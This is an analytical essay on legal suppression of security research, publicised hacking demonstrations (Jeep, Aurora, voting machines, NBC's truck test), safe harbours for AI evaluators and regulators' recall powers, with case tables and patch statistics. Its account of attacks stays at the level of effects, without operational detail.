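The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against computer intrusion, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. A researcher is fairly safe under the Act if she takes apart an insulin pump she owns, but she takes a legal risk if she probes a company's live server without permission, even with good intentions. Fiat Chrysler invoked the same idea in 2015, when it said that manipulating a vehicle remotely without authorisation is a crime.

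A second American law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress had films and music in mind, but cars and tractors also contain locked, copyrighted software, so a researcher can break this law by bypassing a lock to examine the software in her own car. *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, an article by iFixit, a company that campaigns for the right to repair, gives the maximum criminal penalty as five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. In January 2011, Sony sued George Hotz and several others under both laws over their work on the PlayStation 3's security.

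Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. In the United States, anyone may usually work out a secret by studying a product they bought, unless they agreed not to. Many people have agreed, through software licences that forbid taking the program apart or confidentiality agreements they signed as employees. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, and St. Jude sued the short seller Muddy Waters under it. Truth is a defence, but a defendant may have to pay lawyers for years to establish it.

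### Four attempts at control

| Case | Legal claim | What the authorities did | Duration | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Michael Lynn, 2005 | Copyright, trade secrets, contract | Injunction, agreed by both sides | Permanent | The talk and leaked slides |
| Boston transit authority and MIT students, 2008 | Mainly computer intrusion | Temporary ban on disclosure | 10 days | The slides and a confidential report |
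| Hari Prasad, India, 2010 | Theft of a voting machine | Arrest | A week in custody | The full study, months earlier |
| Volkswagen and car-key researchers, 2013 | Breach of confidence | Temporary injunction | About two years | The paper, minus one sentence |

Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company Internet Security Systems, found a way to run his own code on Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Many engineers had assumed that an attacker could at worst crash a router. Lynn's employer first supported his talk at the Black Hat conference, then joined Cisco in withdrawing it. Cisco had people cut the talk's pages out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned, gave the talk anyway on 27 July 2005, and agreed to an injunction the next day.

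In April, Cisco had already patched the flaw that Lynn used, but it had not made clear to customers how serious the flaw was. The lawsuit therefore did not delay the patch. It probably persuaded more network operators to install it than a routine notice would have, because Cisco had sent people to cut pages out of books, which suggested that the material was important.

In Boston, the students had found ways to put false value on the transit system's fare tickets. They were due to speak at DEF CON on Sunday 10 August 2008. The transit authority sued on the Friday, and on the Saturday a federal judge barred them from giving out information that would help anyone attack the fare system. By then the organisers had handed out the slides on a CD. The authority also attached the students' confidential report, which contained more detail than the slides, to its public court filing.

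On 19 August a second judge refused the authority's request to extend the ban for five months while it made repairs. He thought the authority would probably lose because the intrusion law covers sending harmful code to a computer, not giving a talk to people. The authority dropped the case that autumn, and the students agreed to help it. In 2023 four teenagers presented a new attack on its fare cards at the same conference. The authority had already invited them in to explain it.

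India's Election Commission let Hari Prasad, an engineer from Hyderabad, examine its voting machines in 2009, then stopped the session after a manufacturer objected that opening one would infringe its intellectual property. The next year an anonymous source gave him a machine. He worked on it with Halderman and with Rop Gonggrijp, who had led the Dutch campaign against Nedap's machines, and they showed how someone could steal votes by replacing parts.

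Police arrested Prasad on 21 August 2010 over the theft of a voting machine and pressed him to name his source, but he refused. A magistrate granted him bail a week later and saw no sign of dishonest intent. The study had been public since the spring, so the arrest could not suppress it, but it could deter future sources. In 2013 India's Supreme Court told the Election Commission to introduce a paper record of each vote. A politician brought that case, so Prasad's work deserves only part of the credit.

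Volkswagen's case was about Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys. The car will not start unless the chip correctly answers a mathematical challenge. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the chip's secret algorithm from a key-copying program that had been on sale since 2009. They found weaknesses in the algorithm, told the chip's maker nine months before they planned to publish, and had a paper accepted for an August 2013 conference.

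In June 2013 the High Court in London stopped the researchers from publishing a paper that included the algorithm. The judge thought that the makers of the program the researchers had used had probably obtained the algorithm improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. He gave weight to academic free speech but more to the risk of car theft. Volkswagen would have accepted a paper without the algorithm, but the researchers refused because other scientists could not have checked the result. The paper appeared in August 2015 after long negotiations.

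### Newag and the locked trains

The newest of these disputes concerns a deliberate software lock. In 2022 the Polish repair company SPS could not restart several Newag-built Impuls trains after servicing them. The rail operator that had hired SPS fined it a total of 2 million zloty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). SPS called in three members of the hacking group Dragon Sector, who got the trains running after two months of analysis, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, a summary from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

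The three reported finding code that disabled a train after it had stood idle for ten days, as a train in a workshop is likely to do. iFixit reports that a later version waited 21 days and used GPS to check whether the train was near a workshop that Newag did not run. One batch of trains switched off when passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, with passengers aboard. Newag denied adding the locks and suggested that hackers had added them.

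Newag then sued SPS and the three researchers twice. In Warsaw it claimed copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk it claimed unfair competition and infringement of personal rights, which here resembles defamation. iFixit gives the sums as 6.45 million and 5.1 million zloty, together just over $3 million. Woźniak writes in *Newag admits* that the Warsaw case opened on 28 August 2024, and puts that claim at almost 6 million zloty. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for the time the trains stood idle, according to Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*.

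Newag said that the researchers had endangered passengers by modifying the software, but Woźniak reports that the company also conceded they had not modified it. European law lets people take software apart to correct errors, and Newag argued that the researchers cannot have corrected anything if they changed nothing. iFixit calls this "self-contradictory nonsense". Lawyers often argue in the alternative, so the contradiction may not defeat the case, but it badly weakens the complaint about safety.

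After the disclosure, the Polish antitrust authority and prosecutors took up the matter, according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*. In January 2025, Newag (2025) was still blaming unauthorised interference for faults in its trains. It also said that the researchers' public talks amounted to instructions for hacking trains, and that other manufacturers' trains use the same controllers.

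### Did suppression work?

In the American cases, legal action mostly produced publicity. Volkswagen's injunction kept the algorithm out of the scientific literature, but thieves could still buy the program that contained it. The two-year delay would have been most useful if Volkswagen had used it to replace the system in cars already sold. Volkswagen put better systems in newer models but did not recall the old ones. The delay may have prevented some thefts, but nobody knows how many.

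Attempts to suppress demonstrations may succeed more often than these cases suggest, because a researcher who quietly cancels a talk after receiving a lawyer's letter leaves no court record.

Vendors also have a better case for delay than their conduct sometimes suggests. Repairs take time, as GM's did, and publishing a working attack helps people who could never have found the flaw themselves. If publication leads to harm, the researcher does not have to compensate the passengers or drivers. But a delay helps the public only if the company uses it to fix the flaw. The Boston authority at least asked for a specific period and said how it would use it. A court could reasonably ask for both, and could end the order if no repair is under way. Some flaws would still be too expensive for any company to repair, and the choice would then be between telling people about a danger they cannot remove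 and leaving them ignorant of it.

### Protections since then

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital locks. In 2015 the Librarian granted one for good-faith security research on cars, medical devices, voting machines and consumer products, though most of it took effect only a year later. The 2018 round removed most of the limits on device type, and the exemption has been renewed since. The exemption covers bypassing a lock but not distributing tools for doing so.

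In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the intrusion law. The policy removes much of the fear of prison, but a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or private companies. It would not have helped the MIT students, because the transit authority's case against them was civil.

Some countries protect security researchers by law. Since February 2023, Belgium has allowed people to look for flaws in systems without the owner's permission if they do no more than necessary and report what they find promptly. They may not publish without the national cybersecurity centre's consent, so a researcher in Michael Lynn's position could lawfully test the router but would have no right to give the talk without that consent. Portugal adopted an exemption in December 2025. Researchers there must also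 report quickly and delete any data they obtained within ten days of the repair.

These protections fit AI evaluation poorly. They cover security flaws, and someone who tests whether a chatbot discriminates or gives dangerous advice may not be looking for one. Evaluators also usually work through an account that the company can close. In 2024 supporters of this research asked for a copyright exemption that would cover it. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian refused that October. The Office reasoned that the evaluators' obstacles were closed accounts, usage limits and terms of service, which an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks would not remove. That seems to be a correct reading of the statute, but evaluators still face those obstacles. The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the next decision is due.

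The main alternative is a promise from the companies. In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, proposed that AI developers offer two safe harbours. The legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue evaluators who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The technical one would commit it not to close their accounts for such work, and an independent reviewer would help to decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed a supporting letter. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard legal safe harbour for AI testing. Adoption is voluntary, so evaluators are protected only at companies that make the promise, and those may not be the companies that most need testing.

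### The 2026 cryptography request

In the NSA's case, the AI companies themselves held the dangerous knowledge. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the government in the summer about faster-than-expected progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

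The New York Times had reported the request on 3 December. According to the summary of its account in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA approached the two companies some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency. On 8 December the NSA responded that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in one narrow field, so the two accounts may not conflict as much as they appear to.

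Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement on 5 December that neither confirmed nor denied a request to pause. The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates they found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

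As with Cisco's routers, a remedy already existed and the difficulty was getting people to install it. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to the new standards, although no one had publicly demonstrated an attack. The agency acted on private evidence, but everyone else has to trust the companies and the government about how serious the weaknesses are. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks. One weakened a proposed signature scheme and the other worked on a reduced version of a common cipher, and neither threatened a system in use.

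The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts this limited kind of secrecy. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems that people rely on and defenders need time. She objects to slowing the research itself, because codes earn trust by surviving attempts to break them and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite her also have an interest in continuing the research.

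Her argument is very strong against an indefinite stop, but less clear against a pause of a few months while the most important systems move to the new standards. If rivals are far behind, such a pause does little harm and leaves less for a spy to steal. If they are close, defenders lose some of their warning. The people best placed to judge how close rivals are work at the agency that reportedly asked for the pause.

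## Demonstrations staged with journalists and television

Some researchers have asked journalists to take part in their demonstrations. In 2015 two researchers disabled the transmission of a Jeep while the Wired writer Andy Greenberg was driving it at 70 miles an hour, and Fiat Chrysler filed a recall two days after his article appeared. Publicity has often achieved less. After Greenberg took a similar ride in 2013, the carmakers insisted that their cars were safe. NBC broadcast a truck fire in 1992 and later apologised to the manufacturer because it had not told viewers about the igniters under the truck.

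### What a journalist adds

A journalist can be a witness who had no part in building the attack, and can also play the victim. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, viewers saw Lesley Stahl, a correspondent they knew, fail to stop a car. Pictures also reach people who would never read a technical paper. Amit Yoran, a former US cybersecurity chief, said of the Aurora video that talk of "bits and bytes" has less impact than "seeing something catch fire", according to an Associated Press story published by Redmond Channel Partner, *U.S. Video Shows Simulated Hacker Attack* (2007).

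A journalist can also name the product, which tells its owners whom to hold responsible. About two weeks after Wired's article, three Jeep owners sued Fiat Chrysler and the radio's maker, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jeep hackers* (2015). An article's publication date can also put pressure on the company to act. Charlie Miller, one of the Jeep researchers, said that he and his partner report a flaw to the company, then say that they will be at the Black Hat conference and that there will be a story, "and that's what makes them really do something."

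Television may take months to air a demonstration, and companies or regulators may respond before it does. The broadcast cannot have caused those earlier responses, although knowing that it was coming might have prompted them.

| Production | Demonstration | Broadcast | Response before the broadcast | Response after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBO's *Hacking Democracy* | December 2005 | 2 November 2006 | California's expert review | No clear one |
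| CNN's Aurora report | March 2007 | 26 September 2007 | Advisory to utilities, June | House hearing, 17 October |
| *60 Minutes* car segment | August 2014 | 8 February 2015 | GM starts updating cars, November | Senator's report next day, already written |

### The drive in St. Louis

Miller and Chris Valasek told Greenberg to drive the Jeep onto a highway in St. Louis and not to panic, but they did not tell him what they were going to do. From miles away, they turned on the cold air, the radio and the windscreen wipers, and the wiper fluid blocked his view. Then they cut the transmission. In Greenberg's account, quoted by GBH, the Jeep slowed to a crawl on a long overpass with no shoulder, and he saw an 18-wheel lorry approaching from behind. He rolled down an exit ramp and restarted the car. The researchers waited until the Jeep was in a parking lot to attack its brakes and steering.

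The other drivers on the highway had not agreed to take part. The journalist Kashmir Hill called the drive "a really, really dumb stunt" that put them at risk. Hackett (2015) suggested in *Wired Jeep hack* that an empty parking lot or a test track would have been safer, and reported that one angry viewer had apparently called the police.

Miller replied that he and Valasek had first tried the attack on themselves while driving, and had chosen something that looked good but "wasn't actually dangerous". Robert Graham, a security blogger, thought the risk was small and the benefits very large. But when PBS NewsHour asked Greenberg whether a freeway had been the smartest choice, he said "maybe not", and added that the researchers had not known there would be no shoulder where they stopped him. This seriously weakens Miller's defence, because he and Valasek had tested the attack but had not checked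 the stretch of road.

### Did it have to be a highway?

Valasek argued that a safer version would have failed. He pointed out that *60 Minutes* had already shown a similar attack "in a closed environment" and that nobody had cared.

That segment used the Impala that the two universities had first hacked in 2010. It was part of a profile of Dan Kaufman, an official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, which had supported the work. UC San Diego's *UW-UCSD Project Demonstrates Wireless Car Hacking for TV Newsmagazine* (2015) says CBS filmed it in Seattle in August 2014. According to the transcript, CBS News' *DARPA* (2015), the words "Ready Lesley?" appeared on the dashboard. The hackers then sprayed wiper fluid, sounded the horn and slammed on the brakes. On the next lap they disabled the brakes, and Stahl, unable to stop, drove through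 a row of cones.

CBS had agreed to hide the car's make and model, possibly because GM had been working with DARPA on the project, so it covered the logos. Stahl told viewers that it was a "regular new car". The car site Jalopnik still recognised it as an Impala. GM then confirmed that it was a 2009 model with older software, according to Fox News' *GM working to close OnStar security hole dug up by DARPA*, but said it was not sure whether DARPA had modified the software. If CBS had given the car's age and said whether anyone had altered it, it would have been harder for GM to raise that doubt.

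GM's confirmation complicates the usual explanation of the Jeep recall. By February 2015, seven months before Wired published the full story, a remote attack on a GM car had been shown on national television and linked to a named model, yet no recall followed. One difference is that GM was already quietly sending out a repair, so a recall would have added less.

The filming may have sped up that repair. emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* (2015) argues that GM started the update in November 2014 knowing that viewers would recognise its car on television. The argument is plausible but uncertain, because GM was also under pressure over its faulty ignition switches, and Wired dates the demonstration for *60 Minutes* only to "late 2014". If the argument is right, the closed-course test had an effect before the public saw it, and Valasek was wrong to dismiss the test.

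The day after the broadcast, Senator Edward Markey released a report on car security. Stahl had mentioned its main finding on air, that only two of 16 carmakers could detect or respond to an intrusion as it happened. The broadcast publicized the report but did not prompt it.

The highway drive probably attracted a larger audience for the Jeep attack. More than a million people had watched the video within about two weeks. But Wired could have named the same company, described the same flaw and published on the same day if it had filmed on a test track. Valasek has a good case that the article helped bring about the recall, but his case that the highway drive contributed is much weaker.

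### CNN and the smoking generator

The Idaho National Laboratory made the Aurora video for senior policymakers, and Vice President Dick Cheney was among those who watched it. CNN and the Associated Press both obtained it on 26 September 2007, so somebody probably wanted it on the news.

CNN's *Mouse click could plunge city into darkness, experts say* (2007) showed video of the generator shaking and smoking, but left out technical details at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. It also included a projection by the economist Scott Borg that if a third of the country lost power for three months, the cost would be $700 billion, equivalent to 40 to 50 large hurricanes. The destruction of one generator was no evidence that such a blackout was likely. CNN reported the department's caveats that an attacker would need access, a vulnerable system and some knowledge of the equipment,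 and that nobody was known to be attempting such an attack.

Zeller, the relay engineer, complained that CNN had "sensationalized the potential risk". The Associated Press mistakenly called the diesel generator a turbine, which was harmless, but it also reported that the "programming flaw was quietly fixed". That was too reassuring, because the attack exploited ordinary switching and most utilities still had work to do. In *More from the CNN segment and AP article…* (2007), Joe Weiss responded to a manager at the grid's standards body who had called the video unrealistic. Weiss said that it was realistic and that the issue was what to do about it.

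A better defence of the broadcast is that it let Congress debate the problem in public. Representative James Langevin had heard about the problem in January, and a DHS report from March, quoted by Peterson, mentioned an expected briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee. But the public hearing came three weeks after the broadcast. According to an industry message reproduced in Control Global's *Is the Edison Electric Institute in bed with NERC and FERC?* (2007), Congress scheduled the hearing "following the CNN report".

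The committee's leaders already knew most of what CNN reported, but the coverage made it much easier for them to question officials openly. At the hearing, Langevin announced that he and the subcommittee's senior Republican had asked federal energy regulators to investigate how many utilities had acted. In 2008, lawmakers considered giving those regulators emergency powers but did not do so, according to Security Management's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity*.

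### NBC's burning truck

On 17 November 1992 the NBC programme *Dateline* reported on older GM pickup trucks, whose fuel tanks critics considered dangerous in side collisions. Time's *Where NBC Went Wrong* describes 14 minutes of balanced debate followed by 57 seconds of crash footage, in which a truck caught fire. NBC did not tell viewers that the test team had put remote-controlled igniters under the truck.

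GM received a tip, hired detectives and searched junkyards. In February 1993 its chief counsel, Harry Pearce, announced a lawsuit and presented evidence of the igniters at a press conference. According to The Independent, he also said the trucks had loose fuel caps and the burning truck's tank had no hole. NBC first called its report "fair and accurate", but apologised on air the next day and paid GM $2 million for the cost of GM's investigation. The president of NBC News and three producers later resigned.

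It is uncertain whether the igniters started the fire. NBC's consultants blamed a broken headlamp, which they said had lit petrol that spilled when the cap came off, according to Goodale (1993), in *Communications and Media Law*. A later analysis for GM found that the fire had started near the igniters. NBC had also called the crash a "demonstration" rather than a test. It should still have disclosed the igniters, because viewers could not judge the cause of the fire without knowing about them. NBC's own inquiry concluded that the demonstration had "proved nothing", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *NBC Crash Has Impact on Viewers*.

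Other evidence supported the concern about the trucks much better than NBC's footage did. Days before the press conference, an Atlanta jury had found GM negligent and awarded $105.2 million to the parents of a teenager who died when his truck burned after a collision. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, attributed 300 deaths to the trucks' design, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*. GM was under growing pressure to recall 4.7 million trucks, at an estimated cost of $500 million.

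The igniters did not weaken the evidence before the jury, but they let GM turn attention to NBC's conduct. In the opinion of the media lawyer James Goodale, writing in *The Libel Suit That Never Was*, the press conference turned the company into a victim in the public's eyes. Pew Research Center's *NBC's Believability Burned* (1993) found that the public trusted NBC News less afterwards, but this does not show that people trusted the trucks more.

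Security researchers also alter the conditions of their tests. According to Zeller, the Aurora team disabled a protective check but said that all the protection was in place. If that is right, the team gave its critics an argument it could have avoided by describing the set-up fully.

### Wide coverage, little action

Greenberg's 2013 ride was similar to the 2015 ride in most respects. Miller and Valasek, then working with a DARPA grant, let him drive the wired-up Toyota and Ford for more than an hour. They had tried to share their findings with both companies before going public. The story appeared in Forbes and on NBC's *Today* show, and included an anecdote about Miller crushing his lawnmower after forgetting that the attack was still running. According to KALW's *With Smarter Cars, The Doors Are Open To Hacking Dangers* (2013), both companies still considered their cars safe because a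 driver would notice someone wiring in a computer.

For the HBO film *Hacking Democracy*, filmmakers followed the campaigner Bev Harris for three years. Ion Sancho, the elections supervisor in Leon County, let them film the hack of his Diebold scanner. The film shows the scanner reporting a false result and a county official breaking down in tears. According to Computerwoche's *Hacks, lies and videotape*, Diebold had not seen the film when it demanded that HBO withdraw it, and apparently confused it with another one.

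The film's promoters overstated both the attack and its effect. The paper ballots still held the true result, although the website Hacking Democracy says that the hacker changed the votes "virtually undetectably". An hour before the test, the county had already agreed to replace its machines, but the website says that Sancho replaced them because he was so shocked. California certified Diebold's systems before the film was shown, despite the findings of the state's own experts.

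HBO first showed *Hacking Democracy* five days before the 2006 midterm elections. In a comment on The BRAD BLOG's *HBO to Premier ‘Hacking Democracy’ Just Prior to November Election!*, Harris argued that television would reach people who did not read about voting machines. Other readers complained that the film came too late to act on. They were right about that election, since no state could replace its machines in five days. A publication date puts useful pressure on officials only if they have time to act before it or soon after.

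Dutch television broadcast the Nedap attack a month before HBO's premiere. The Netherlands later returned to paper ballots, but only after an official commission had made a recommendation.

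## Legal authority and a ready fix as conditions for action

Demonstrations have usually brought quick results where a fix already existed and someone had the legal power to demand it, as with the Jeep in 2015. Neither condition is necessary, since Facebook encrypted its site without being ordered to, and Medtronic recalled insulin pumps it could not repair. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee action either. Georgia's election officials have had a patch and the power to install it since March 2023 but have not done so.

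### What the regulators could order

NHTSA can order a recall when it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA (2016) explained how it interprets this standard in a bulletin on automated driving technology. Investigators usually establish a defect by counting failures, but if they know the cause, as they may with a software error, they can establish one without any failures. The risk test concerns future harm, and in a 1977 case about carburettors that could start engine fires, a federal appeals court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of future injuries was unreasonable. NHTSA also considers some defects unsafe however few people they are likely to hurt, including those that cause a loss of control.

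This test suits a demonstration, which has no victims. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the Jeep recall, it recorded no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths. The only incident on the form was the researchers' demonstration, counted under "Other".

A security flaw is still hard to judge by the test, because a car with an open port is dangerous only if somebody attacks it, whereas worn parts fail by themselves. Nobody disputed in the carburettor case that some fires would happen, but a carmaker could argue that an attack is too unlikely to count. Fiat Chrysler denied that its flaw was a defect but agreed to the recall, so no court had to decide. NHTSA left cybersecurity out of its final bulletin and promised later guidance, but insisted that it had authority over the subject.

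The FDA's test looks harder to meet. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a device if there is a reasonable probability that it would cause serious harm or death. After offering the company a hearing, it can extend the order to a recall. The FDA doesn't have to show that anyone has been hurt, but a reasonable probability of serious harm is hard to establish for an attack that nobody has seen outside a laboratory. In practice, manufacturers carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily. The FDA then classifies each one, from Class I for the most dangerous products to Class III for the least, so that hospitals know how urgent it is, but the classification doesn't require anyone to act.

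The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had the weakest position of the three. The industry's standards body, NERC, writes each grid standard, and FERC can approve it or send it back but cannot change the wording. Two FERC lawyers, First and Faugust (2025), call this a "thumbs up or thumbs down role" in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. NERC's board had approved draft text for a law on mandatory standards in February 1999. The blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to more than 50 million people, led Congress to pass the law in 2005 and give FERC even this limited power.

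In *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats*, FERC's chairman, Kelliher (2008), described how slowly a standard reached FERC. Industry volunteers draft it and post it for public comment. Three-quarters of the ballot pool must vote, and two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favour. The first cybersecurity standards took about three years. They let a utility use "reasonable business judgment", or skip some measures if it documented its "acceptance of risk". The open process would also have revealed a flaw like Aurora to attackers before utilities had dealt with it.

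Utilities could also decide which of their facilities were critical and therefore covered by the rules. *Testimony of Joseph McClelland* (McClelland, 2009) reports that only 29% of the generation owners and operators that replied to a December 2008 survey named any critical assets. Aurora was an attack on generators, so most of these companies had placed themselves outside the rules most relevant to it.

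But FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject and set a deadline, and First and Faugust write that it has often used this power. McClelland (2015) told the Senate in *Testimony of Joseph McClelland* that such an order had produced two proposed standards on solar storms by July 2015. In the case of Aurora, Kelliher complained mainly that this route was too slow and too public, so FERC's authority there was weak rather than absent.

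### The emergency power of 2015

Kelliher asked Congress in September 2008 to let FERC act quickly against threats to national security. Congress created an emergency power on 4 December 2015, but gave it to the Secretary of Energy. Under section 824o–1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, the President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The Secretary can then, without notice or a hearing, order NERC, its regional bodies or any owner, user or operator of critical grid equipment to take emergency measures. Each order expires within 15 days unless the President makes a new determination.

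This power would probably not have forced the Aurora repairs. It applies only during an attack or a solar storm, or when there is "imminent danger" of one, and a test in Idaho did not qualify. A 15-day order also suits temporary steps, such as cutting off remote access to relays, better than permanent changes at thousands of sites. Congress gave the Energy Department 180 days to write procedures for issuing orders, but they took effect on 10 January 2018 (Federal Register, 2018), about 19 months late.

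### Eleven cases compared

In the table, "authority" means that a public body could legally compel the change. A "ready fix" is a remedy that someone could have applied within weeks, including a substitute such as paper ballots. Each delay starts at the private notice or public demonstration that reached the responsible party, unless the cell lists another starting point.

| Case | Known before? | Authority | Ready fix | Party named publicly | Publicity | Result | Delay |
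|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Impala, 2010 | No | NHTSA | No | Not until 2015 | Low for GM | Update sent to cars | About 4½ years |
| Jeep, 2015 | Yes | NHTSA | Yes | Yes | High | Recall | 2 days after the article |
| Aurora, nuclear plants, 2007 | Physical effect | Nuclear regulator | Yes | No | None yet | Short-term measures finished | 3 months |
| Aurora, other utilities, 2007 | Physical effect | Weak | Yes | No | High from September | Uneven voluntary work | Unfinished after 15 months |
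| Facebook, 2010 | Yes | No mandate | Yes | Yes | High | Encryption optional, then default | 3 months, then 30 more |
| Medtronic insulin pumps, 2011 | Unclear | FDA | No | Yes | High | Recall for replacement | Almost 8 years |
| Hospira Symbiq pump, 2015 | Flaws in a related pump | FDA | Partly | Yes | Moderate | Advice to stop using it | 5 weeks |
| St. Jude pacemakers, 2016 | Partly | FDA | No | Yes | High | Recall for an update | 12 months |
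| California touchscreens, 2006 | Yes | Secretary of state | Yes, paper | Yes | High | Most restricted | 11 months |
| Georgia touchscreens, 2021 | No | Secretary of state | From March 2023 | Yes | High | No patch installed | Over 3½ years since the patch |
| GPS receivers, 2012 | Yes | None over receivers in general | Partly | No | High | Voluntary guidance | 7½ years |

Legal authority was not necessary at Facebook, which controlled its own servers and could protect its users without visiting anyone's home or workplace. Most other websites also encrypted their traffic later without a legal mandate. Google had no legal power over them, but it could press them to encrypt, somewhat as a regulator would, by labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" in its browser.

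Legal authority was also not enough when the agency holding it didn't see attackers as its problem, as GM's Impala shows. NHTSA heard about the attack in 2010, when the court rulings behind the unreasonable-risk test were already more than 30 years old, yet no recall followed. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, recalls in UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* that neither the carmakers nor the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, then considered security a critical function. The FDA had similarly overlooked security before 2011.

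A ready fix comes closer to being necessary, at least for a fast response. All five changes that took less than a year used all or part of an existing remedy, and the three slowest began without a complete one. But this evidence is partly circular, because a company that already intends to act is more likely to have a fix ready. Fiat Chrysler had one in July 2015 because its supplier had been working on the flaw since January 2014.

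It is also hard to say whether GM lacked a fix. *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (Cluley, 2015) raises the possibility that GM exploited flaws in its own cars to deliver its eventual update. Over-the-air updates were still rare five years after the Impala attack, when *Automakers trying to prevent hackers from commandeering cars* (Krisher, 2015) named only Tesla and BMW as carmakers that could send them. Still, GM could have called owners in to dealers once it had written the software. If the table counted this as a ready fix that GM had failed to look for, the Impala would become another case in which authority and a fix brought no quick result.

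The FDA had full power to recall the insulin pumps, but the pumps couldn't be patched. The 2019 recall shows that a patch isn't essential, since a company can replace the product. But replacement costs far more than sending out software, which helps explain the eight-year wait. The FDA could have tried to order a recall in 2011, but it would have been asking patients to give up life-sustaining pumps because of an attack that had never hurt anyone.

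Georgia is the clearest evidence that legal authority and a ready fix are not enough to produce action. The official who could have the patch installed would also have had to organise the work, ask for the money and admit that the patch was needed. By contrast, NHTSA bore none of the cost when it asked Fiat Chrysler for a recall, and California's secretary of state could require counties to use paper ballots. Authority seems to work better when its holder does not also have to carry out the repair.

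The Aurora cases come closest to a fair test of the effect of legal authority. Nuclear plants and other utilities received similar advice, but only the nuclear plants had a regulator's deadline. However, there were also fewer nuclear plants, and they were better organised.

For the Jeep, legal authority mainly changed how far the fix spread. In Stellantis North America's *Unhacking the hack* (2015), Fiat Chrysler wrote of the software fix that a recall would "expedite its proliferation". It also wrote that it had begun distributing the software "before any compromise was demonstrated", but this is true only of the public demonstration.

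These eleven cases cannot settle how much each factor matters. Even if every answer in the first five columns after the case name were yes or no, most of the 32 possible combinations would have no example. The cases were also chosen because they are famous and well documented, which probably makes action look more common than it is. They influenced one another as well. For example, the quiet disclosure to GM helped persuade the Jeep researchers to go public. Several cells, including the one for GM's fix, are judgement calls.

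### What larger samples show

Studies of software flaws have far larger samples. The best known is by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, who found that disclosure speeds up patches. They used a hazard model to estimate how public disclosure changes the chance that a still-unpatched flaw is patched on a given day. They also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and that open-source developers were faster than closed-source companies.

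Disclosure was not randomly assigned, so the estimate could still be biased. If researchers tend to publish when they hear that a patch is nearly ready, disclosure will seem to speed up patches that were coming anyway. If they publish because a vendor has ignored them, the estimate will understate disclosure's effect.

Competition also pushes vendors to act, because a vendor that patches later than a rival looks bad to customers. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman and colleagues found that vendors patched faster when more companies had the same flaw. GM had no rival with the same flaw in 2010, since the attack was on its own OnStar system, and the public did not know whose car it was.

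The best-known figures on 90-day deadlines come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and normally publishes them if the maker has not released a fix in time. In February 2022 it reported on 376 flaws it had sent to makers under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. Makers had fixed 351 (93.4%) and declined to fix 14, and the other 11 were still open. The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Linux developers averaged 25 days from 2019 to 2021 and Microsoft 83, which fits the earlier finding about open-source software.

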